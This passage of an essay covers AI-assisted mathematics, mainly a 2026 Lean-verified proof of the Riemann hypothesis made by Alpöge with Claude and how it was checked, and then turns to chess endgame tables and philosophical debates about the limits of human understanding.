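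A draw with Carlsen is far beyond a model rated 1500, but the comparison is unfair because the model learned only from weak players without coaches. A fair opponent would be a large team of players rated below 1000, with time to discuss and vote on every move. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abreu and colleagues tested their models against such a team. The chess models outperform each contributor, and do so in seconds rather than the weeks a crowd needs, but no one has shown whether they outperform the contributors as a team.

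To go clearly beyond the team, a model would have to find something that its sources lacked even collectively. Abreu and colleagues call this skill discovery and leave it outside their framework. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of a language model trained on text from before 1931, proposes looking for it by testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions. Its examples include Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. A success might not count as skill discovery, because the necessary ideas may already have been in print by 1930, scattered among different authors. The model would then have combined what its sources knew, as a well-read engineer of the time might have done.

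## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before it was understood

One way to test whether a machine can go beyond its sources is to give it a famous open problem, because a solution has to contain something nobody had worked out. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Other mathematicians established within a day that the proof was correct, although none of them could explain it.

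### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, the numbers greater than 1 that can be divided only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any number x. For x = 1,000,000 it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis limits how large this error can become. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for every x from 2,657 upwards is less than

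√x × ln x / 8π

At one million this limit is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of another function, zeta:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend zeta to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to prove. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and a zero off the line would make the count swing more widely than the limit allows.

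Riemann thought the hypothesis "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very likely) but did not need it for his eight-page memoir, as Claude recounts in an earlier paper on the zeros of zeta. The Clay Mathematics Institute later offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true, according to Maier in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

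### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Claude's earlier paper came out of a failed attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which a member of Anthropic's staff had asked it to work on. Anthropic reported that Claude found a related new result along the way. The successful work ran from 6 October to 16 November 2026, according to Alpöge's published timeline.

It built on Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the problem, which involves counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of those points. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, even if repeated zeros count more than once, as 3 counts twice in (x − 3)². So if the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each point counts ten times, there are at most 100 points.

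Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, because mathematicians detect repetition by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge chose this from dozens of Claude's ideas as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

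A person and a model therefore made the proof together, and in proving the hypothesis they outperformed everyone who had tried in 167 years. How much each contributed is harder to judge, because the evidence is Alpöge's own recollection and a timeline that Claude compiled for him. His account gives much of the credit to the model, which leaves less for him but benefits his employer, whose shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge says that the timing was not meant to help the company. Claude's earlier failure suggests that his guidance was important, but Anthropic may also have been using a better model by October.

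Alpöge said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. At its first theorem, he found an explanation that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. He released only a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Williams (2026) estimated in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this was more Lean code than people had ever written.

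### How a computer checks a proof

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition of a formal proof that David Hilbert developed about a century ago. It is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". Here is a fragment of one:

1. 6 is even.
2. If 6 is even, then 6 × 7 is even.
3. 6 × 7 is even.

A program can confirm that line 3 follows by comparing it with the two lines above, and the comparison doesn't depend on what "even" means. Lean's rules are richer, but they work on the same principle. A small program called the kernel checks every inference. If the kernel is correct, it will reject an invalid step even when the person or model that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest.

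A proof that passes the kernel may still not prove what people think it does. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained what else to check. One of his examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. He wrote a formal version that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone wrongly defined zeta so that it had no zeros except the easy ones, the "Riemann hypothesis" would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

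People therefore have to read the statement. In Lean, the hypothesis takes one line: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the sum is infinite there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. This line was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced such a statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to fit the proof.

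Alpöge and Claude also proved four theorems that extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Three of these statements were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of them rely on a "greater than" sign to exclude real zeros that do not lie on the line, and would be false with "greater than or equal to".

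The theorem's statement could look right but mean something else if a term had been redefined somewhere in the 17 million lines. To rule this out, volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file using only Mathlib's definitions. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly the same statement, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

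The proof might also assume what it is supposed to prove. Anyone can add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this trick is easy to detect. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one.

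The remaining risk is the kernel, which is also a program, and Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Independent programmers have written other kernels, and a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each one that accepted it. Two of these kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, and he checked that too. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these results:

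| | Original proof | Shortened proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Lean | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files compiled without errors | All 175,187 | All 794 |
| Axioms used | Three standard ones | Three standard ones |
| Files accepted by Lean's kernel | All 175,187 | All 794 |
| Independent checking | One other kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems involved | Four other kernels accepted the proof |

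The volunteers also had to protect their computers. Lean files can contain commands as well as proofs, and Buzzard warns that code written by an AI could in theory delete a user's files. The independent kernels therefore checked an exported list of proof steps, about 62 gigabytes in size, which could not run any commands.

### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose you want to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117. If you divide by each prime in turn, you will succeed at the 169th, which is 1,009. If someone tells you the answer is 1,009 × 1,013, you can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the answer and the work of checking it widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 100-digit primes takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly, but recovering them by trying every prime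 would take at least 10⁹⁶ divisions. Better methods need far fewer steps, but still vastly more than the multiplication.

Proofs are also much harder to find than to check. If each line has ten plausible choices, there are 10⁵⁰ possible fifty-line proofs, but checking one takes only fifty steps. Good mathematicians, like good chess players, avoid most of the bad choices, but the search can still take generations. Once Alpöge and Claude had written out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the con-leche kernel checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

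This kind of verification is much stronger than testing Thompson's circuit or KataGo, which could still fail in conditions the tests left out. The kernel checks every step of an argument that covers all the zeros at once, rather than testing zeta at a sample of points, so no untested case is left where the theorem might fail.

The drawback is that someone has to write out every step of a formal proof. Checking an ordinary written proof is much slower, because its author leaves out whatever an expert can supply, and readers can miss errors in the gaps. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

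A second claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the difference even more clearly. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Masullo's proof was far easier to read than Alpöge's, but it was wrong. It depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

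### What people understand so far

On the day the Riemann proof was released, nobody understood why it works. A few days later, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The length of the Lean code makes the proof look harder to understand than it is. Specialists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades when Claude translated it into 13 million lines of Lean, over eleven days earlier in 2026. Anthropic reported that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof is also more than 200 times shorter than the original. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the original would take 16 years to read and the short version less than a month. But most of the short version is dense code, and a reader could follow each line without seeing the plan of the proof.

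Rubinstein has written a guide to the plan with the help of Claude and two other AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and treats only the original zeta function. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from a main inequality, which limits the size of a certain weighted sum over powers of primes, and two further estimates. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen separate hypotheses, stated in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so these gaps cast no doubt on the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, but they leave the main inequality, the step a reader would most like to understand, without a full explanation.

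By 30 November, according to McBurnett, Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. Bartosz Naskręcki had built an interactive map of the proof with links to the Lean code. The company Axiom had extended the method to many other number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalised as part of that work. Extending a method usually shows understanding of it, but Axiom develops AI systems for mathematics, so the extension may reflect a machine's understanding more than a person's.

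Unlike the original proof, these English accounts also have no kernel to check them, and most so far come from language models. In September, OpenAI announced a result about the equations of fluid flow and published both a written proof and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which Torres summarises, found that the two did not correspond. The Lean check was therefore no evidence that the written argument was right. An account of the Riemann proof could likewise be fluent and persuasive but wrong about how the proof works.

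After two weeks, people still only partly understand the Riemann proof. Alpöge expects much simpler versions soon, and nothing yet suggests that the argument is beyond understanding in principle. The delay is also fairly harmless, because a theorem has no effect until somebody decides to use it, unlike the machines Wiener worried about, which act before anyone can criticise them.

### Hundreds of results at once

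The Riemann proof had the attention of some of the world's best number theorists, but most AI-generated proofs get much less. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results from an unpublished model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI described 372 results as solving open problems or making substantial progress on them. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

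The method was very different from Alpöge's weeks of collaboration. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and the average running time was three hours (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). People apparently contributed very little mathematics beyond supplying the problems.

Buzzard's questions show how much checking remained. Only 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Three papers without Lean code contained a sign error and were retracted. Buzzard had no reason to expect further failures, but in November many of the papers had not yet been through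 all the tests.

One reader judged that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard even for specialists, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon. A colleague of that reader asked Claude to rewrite one of them and got a better version, so some of the difficulty lay in the writing, and OpenAI could have reduced it. The reader also predicted that people would eventually understand the proofs and write enlightening versions, but that this would take time.

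McBurnett's experience shows that someone can check a proof without understanding it. He downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them".

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had argued about unreadable proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then ran for more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of them could occur in such a map, and no person could repeat all of its calculations by hand.

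In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected to be able to survey a proof, which means going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it works. Nobody could survey the proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone who accepted it was relying partly on the belief that a machine had worked properly, which is a belief about the physical world, like those in experimental science. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof.

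Tymoczko illustrated the point with an imaginary community of mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is so brilliant that the others come to accept his word even when they cannot follow his reasons, and they start writing "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was much the same. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point about Lean in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself.

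They are right that a person who trusts a check has not seen why the theorem is true. But the Martians can only ask Simon again, while anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a kernel's check, use a different kernel or write a new one. Mathematicians also relied on authority long before computers, and a kernel seems a better authority than the one it replaced. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood, and most people who used the theorem trusted their colleagues. When Axiom formalised the proof in 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

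The four-colour theorem has had a formal proof for years, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Formalisation removed most of the doubt about whether the original programs had worked, but the proof is no easier to survey. Appel and Haken devised the strategy for the original proof themselves and could explain it in a lecture, leaving only the individual cases to the machine. For the Riemann proof, however, Claude supplied much of the strategy, and people are still trying to explain that part.

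### What a proof is for

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them has only ever been a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, accepts this and asks what mathematicians should reward instead of proofs. He suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which he hopes would have the prestige that solving an open problem has had until now.

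The most detailed case comes from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem solving into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it, explains it clearly and persuades other mathematicians to absorb it into their work. Finally, the field gives the result its best proof and a place in the textbooks. Before AI, finding a proof usually required understanding the problem well enough to help with the other stages, so rewarding the first person to find one did little harm. AI breaks this link, and Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can check them, and checked proofs faster than people can explain them.

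Better writing by AI would solve only part of the problem. When people write up a hard proof, they tend to leave signs of the difficult steps, perhaps an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. Tao worries that an AI will remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified".

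Tao thinks a solution can even do damage. In a series of Mastodon posts in September, Tao (2026) discussed the problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The answer would hardly affect weather forecasts, because engineers and scientists already know from experience how well the equations work. Mathematicians wanted to solve the problem mainly for the methods they would develop along the way. An AI-produced answer that teaches them nothing may spoil the problem as a source of new ideas.

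A correct result is useful before anyone understands it, and the Riemann hypothesis is a better example of this than the fluid equations. Verifying the proof also established every theorem that had been proved on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. For example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime in the 1970s, but its guarantee depended on the generalised hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude have now proved. Anyone can now rely on that guarantee without knowing what a theta lift is. Within two days, volunteers had also combined the new proof with existing Lean code, without needing to understand the proof, to establish Robin's inequality, a limit on how large the sum of a number's divisors can be.

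Hales, who proved a famous conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, values mathematics most for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A formal proof contributes to that reliability whether or not anyone can explain it. Buzzard is also optimistic. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he says he is extremely excited about the future of the field, but acknowledges that many of his colleagues are upset.

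The two sides disagree less about the Riemann proof than their language suggests. Tao does not doubt verified theorems, and Alpöge has promised to explain the argument properly. On the day of the release, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them and put the Riemann proof last. He expected that understanding it would take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask.

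It is harder to say who will do this work for less famous results. An AI can find and check a proof in hours, while an expert may need months to explain it, and universities have mostly given jobs and prizes for finding proofs. The Riemann proof attracted a crowd of volunteers within days because the problem was so famous. By August 2026, the Erdős problems database, which collects open questions associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao wrote that for a substantial number of these, no expert had volunteered to check the proof, and some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to check them.

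## Chess endgame tables and the limits of human understanding

Chess endgame tables list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left on the board. The program that computes such a table is short, and its programmers can explain every line of it. Yet nobody can explain many of the winning moves it finds, and chess players can't be sure that anyone ever will.

### Working backwards from checkmate

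The American mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method in 1965. A computer lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backwards with two rules. If it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position that is lost for Black, White wins. If it is Black's turn and every legal move leads to a position that White wins, Black loses. The computer repeats these rules, for both colours, until they mark no new positions. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

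King and queen against a lone king makes a small example, with about 37,000 arrangements once the program leaves out mirror images. Letters name the columns of the board and numbers the rows. Starting from two checkmates, the program finds a win in two moves like this:

| Step | Turn | White king | White queen | Black king | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | c6 | b7 | b8 | Checkmate |
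| 1 | Black | c6 | d7 | d8 | Checkmate |
| 2 | White | c6 | h7 | b8 | Mate in one, by queen to b7 |
| 2 | White | c6 | h7 | d8 | Mate in one, by queen to d7 |
| 3 | Black | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black can go only to b8 or d8, and loses either way |
| 4 | White | c5 | h7 | c8 | Mate in two, by king to c6 |

The king move in the last row is easy to explain, because from c6 the king protects both squares where the queen may give mate. The whole ending is nearly as easy to explain. White never needs more than ten moves, and a beginner can learn to win by driving the black king to the edge of the board and bringing up the white king, although this method takes more moves than the table's best play.

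Bigger tables depend on smaller ones, since a capture with seven pieces on the board leaves six. The procedure is still short. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) gives a version of about ten lines that checks that a given strategy for White always wins. Verifying a finished table is also simple. If an entry lists mate in 20, some white move must lead to a position where Black can hold out for exactly 19 more moves, and no white move may lead to a faster mate.

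### Wins that take hundreds of moves

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first full seven-piece table in August 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes and took five months on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once. There are almost a hundred times as many positions with eight pieces. A complete eight-piece table is "not on the horizon", but Lichess' *Op1* announced a partial one in 2025, limited to positions where a white and a black pawn stand in each other's way. These are 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games.

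A table outperforms every human player, past or present, when judged by the result of the game. It also has no weakness like KataGo's, because it covers every position in its endgames. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) could therefore use tables as a perfect standard for finding blunders in recorded human games.

The length of the longest wins surprised people. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* recounts that Lewis Stiller's 1991 thesis revealed a six-piece position in which White needs 262 moves to give mate. The seven-piece record, found in 2012, is 549 moves, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight. People then speculated that eight pieces would produce a mate in more than 1,000 moves. The longest eight-piece win found so far takes 584 moves to reach checkmate, a winning capture or a promotion.

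Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer, played through Stiller's wins and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Guy Haworth, who keeps the records of these wins, hoped players might one day explain them using chess principles. A commentator on the 549-move win was doubtful. He thought at least 1,000 of its 1,097 moves, counting both sides, would always be beyond his understanding.

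Neither man based his impression on a test of grandmasters. The games of champions provide firmer evidence. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black could save a draw on move 66 only by putting his bishop in the corner. Lichess notes that this took about thirty years to establish convincingly, although the ending was one of the most famous ever played.

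### Four obstacles to understanding

People who say they cannot understand a table may mean four different things.

One obstacle is length, since reading the seven-piece table at one position a second would take more than 13 million years. Length alone doesn't make the table mysterious. A player can pick any position in the 549-move win, ask what happens if Black tries something else, and follow the answer to the end. Taking notes, using computers and dividing the work among many people all help with length.

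Another limit is speed. In the tie-break of the 2012 world championship match against Viswanathan Anand, Boris Gelfand made a decisive mistake on his 75th move. According to Chessdom, the tables detected it instantly. Gelfand might have found the right move with a free afternoon, but he was playing against the clock. Understanding a position after the game is enough for writing a book on endgames, but it doesn't change the result.

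People may also lack concepts. Even a short explanation, read with plenty of time, is useless if it depends on an idea the reader has never met. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) turned tables for a Chinese board game with animal pieces into decision trees, which sort positions by a series of simple questions. The trees showed that parity, whether a number is odd or even, matters a great deal when each side has one piece. To someone without the idea of odd and even, the same table would look arbitrary. Teaching can supply missing concepts, and it probably supplied some to the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's puzzles.

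When people miss a winning move, it is easy to confuse not having considered it with lacking the concepts to understand it. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a composed puzzle that was supposed to end in a draw, with Black capturing a queen and leaving White in stalemate. The table showed that Black can win by leaving the queen alone and moving the rook elsewhere. This move was "so contrary to instinct" that nobody had considered it. But any club player can follow the refutation, so the people who missed it had all the concepts they needed.

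The last obstacle is that there may be *no shorter explanation*. Suppose moving the king to e6 wins, while moving it to d6 only draws because eighty moves later a knight will arrive one square short of where White needs it. If each of Black's defences against e6 fails for a different reason of this kind, the only full explanation of why e6 wins is a list of all those failures, and no person or machine, however clever, could find a concept that shortens it.

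### Logical depth

The ten-line procedure generates the entire table, which seems to conflict with the absence of a shorter explanation. The American physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett devised a measure that helps here. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) explains that he wanted to say what a living cell has that a gas lacks. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is the wrong measure for this. A record of a million coin tosses scores very high because no program much shorter than the record can produce it, yet the record contains nothing to understand.

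Bennett defined the *logical depth* of an object as the computing time needed to produce it from a nearly shortest description. A million zeros are shallow, because a tiny program prints them quickly. Random coin tosses are shallow too, because the program that contains them can just print them. A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a long time.

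In the formal definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be made at least s bits shorter. The significance condition prevents an object from counting as shallow just because a program that already contains it can print it quickly. For the seven-piece table, such a program is 18.4 terabytes long, which is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits more than necessary, since a short program can produce the same table slowly.

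The table is probably deep, but nobody has proved it. Any program needs time to write out so many results, so the table's depth depends on how much more time the program needs. If a few pages of rules could give each result quickly, the table would lose most of its depth. Nobody has found such rules or shown that they can't exist, and Bennett points out that proving an object deep can take an exponential amount of work. Depth is a property of the whole table. A single entry, such as "White wins", is as easy to print as a single zero, but establishing that it is true takes work.

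A chess player needs an explanation short enough to remember, quick enough to use and built from ideas she already has. The program is short, but it is far too slow for her to use. The table gives quick answers but is far too long to remember. There is short, quick advice for winning with king and queen against king. Nobody has found such advice for the 549-move win, and there may be none.

### Deutsch: time and memory are the only limits

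The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the central passage, in which Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's speculation that parts of reality may be beyond the human brain, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

Deutsch replies that Rees could mean one of two things. If he means that brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can supply what is missing, as pencil and paper have done for centuries, and both brains and computers are already universal in the range of things they can compute. Rees could instead mean that some other intelligence could understand what people never could, even with any amount of such help. Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal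 to the supernatural".

The seven-piece table fits the first half of the dilemma well. If the larger of the two machines ran throughout at a billion simple steps a second for each stream, it performed roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ steps. A person doing one step a second would need about 160 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe. Computers finished the table in five months, and anyone can now look up the answers for free.

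It is less clear whether anyone would understand them this way. Readers of the passage objected that carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding its result. One said he could probably work through an enormous calculation, given endless time and paper, and still have nothing to say about the resulting number. If a man and his notebook together produce the right answer, the understanding may belong to the pair rather than to him. Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining either, so his argument works only if there is an explanation for people to find.

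The table suggests that a fact, such as a knight arriving one square short, can be entirely natural and calculable but have no explanation much shorter than the calculation. Deutsch's dilemma leaves out this possibility. It partly supports him, because a superhuman mind would have no better explanation of the move than people do, only a larger memory to hold the details. But it may also make his view less comforting, since being able to explain everything explicable is less of an achievement if many useful facts can't be explained.

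Another objection is that Deutsch's claim may not hold for every individual. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that anyone can easily expand a brain's speed and memory. He cited a survey that put 21–24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, which includes some who cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether adults at that level could explain quantum computing. Deutsch's claim is more plausible for humanity as a whole, working over centuries with all its tools, than for an individual with a book.

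### Chomsky and McGinn: minds with fixed limits

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) distinguishes problems, which a species can in principle solve, from mysteries, which it can't. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, however much training they get, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky expects that whatever gives minds their great scope also limits them, just as the genes that make a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. A person may be able to solve what is a mystery to a rat, and some other intelligence might find human mysteries simple.

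Deutsch and his supporters say that the search for better explanations can go on without end. Chomsky grants that it may be infinite but replies that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". For example, there are infinitely many English sentences, and none of them is Greek. Endless progress could therefore still leave permanent gaps in our understanding, though this doesn't show that there are any.

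In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, even though electrons exist. McGinn argues that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He considers centuries of failure to find that explanation "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so he also argues that neither introspection nor studying the brain could reveal it.

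Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory with being able to produce one but unable to grasp it intuitively. They say his arguments concern only the second. They don't discuss chess, but an endgame table fits that case closely. People made it, and it is a complete and accurate account of its positions, but nobody can grasp it intuitively.

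So the table is not an example of closure in McGinn's sense. Each move in the 549-move win is a legal move of a familiar piece, and people can check every reply. At most, people may be unable to grasp some unknown set of ideas that would make sense of the moves as a whole. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor says that people may not be clever enough for a problem or may be "smart in the wrong way". More memory would help people with the long list of variations, but it wouldn't supply a missing idea.

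Researchers could also use the table to help test whether people have limits like the rat's. The maze experiment is convincing because the experimenter knows the rule and can see that the rat does not learn it. No one has that advantage when studying people, so when they fail to explain something, Deutsch can always say they need more time, and McGinn that they will never succeed. But a table supplies the right answers without an explanation. Researchers could train players on thousands of positions from one difficult ending and then test them on new ones without the table. They could also have a computer search for short, quick rules that predict the same results.

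If the players learned to find the winning moves, that would be evidence against a fixed limit, at least for this ending. If the computer found compact rules that the players still couldn't learn to use after long teaching, Chomsky and McGinn would have their first good human example of such a limit. If neither succeeded, the most likely conclusion would be that the ending has no shorter explanation, which would not show a limit specific to human minds. Chomsky (2020) recommends using experiments to find people's limits while also pushing against them.

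### Yampolskiy: accurate or comprehensible, but not both

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages on the basis of a hundred facts about the applicant. People couldn't follow an explanation that listed all hundred facts with their weights. An explanation that gave only the two most important would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and could have changed the decision.

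Yampolskiy compares explaining with compressing a file to show that the problem can't always be solved. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty string, so no method can shorten all eight without losing information. The same holds at any length. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than a copy of the whole model.

Endgame tables show that compression is the wrong measure of whether people can understand something. The seven-piece table can be compressed into a short program, but people still can't follow its moves. Nobody is puzzled by a record of coin tosses, even though it can't be compressed at all. The counting argument also shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that an AI's decisions are among them.

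Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements are unprovable. If explaining a decision is like proving a statement, some decisions cannot be explained. The argument doesn't apply to the endgame table, because a finite calculation settles every position. He also admits that translating decisions into statements may not preserve their meaning, and he gives no reason to expect that a machine's practical choices will depend on unprovable truths.

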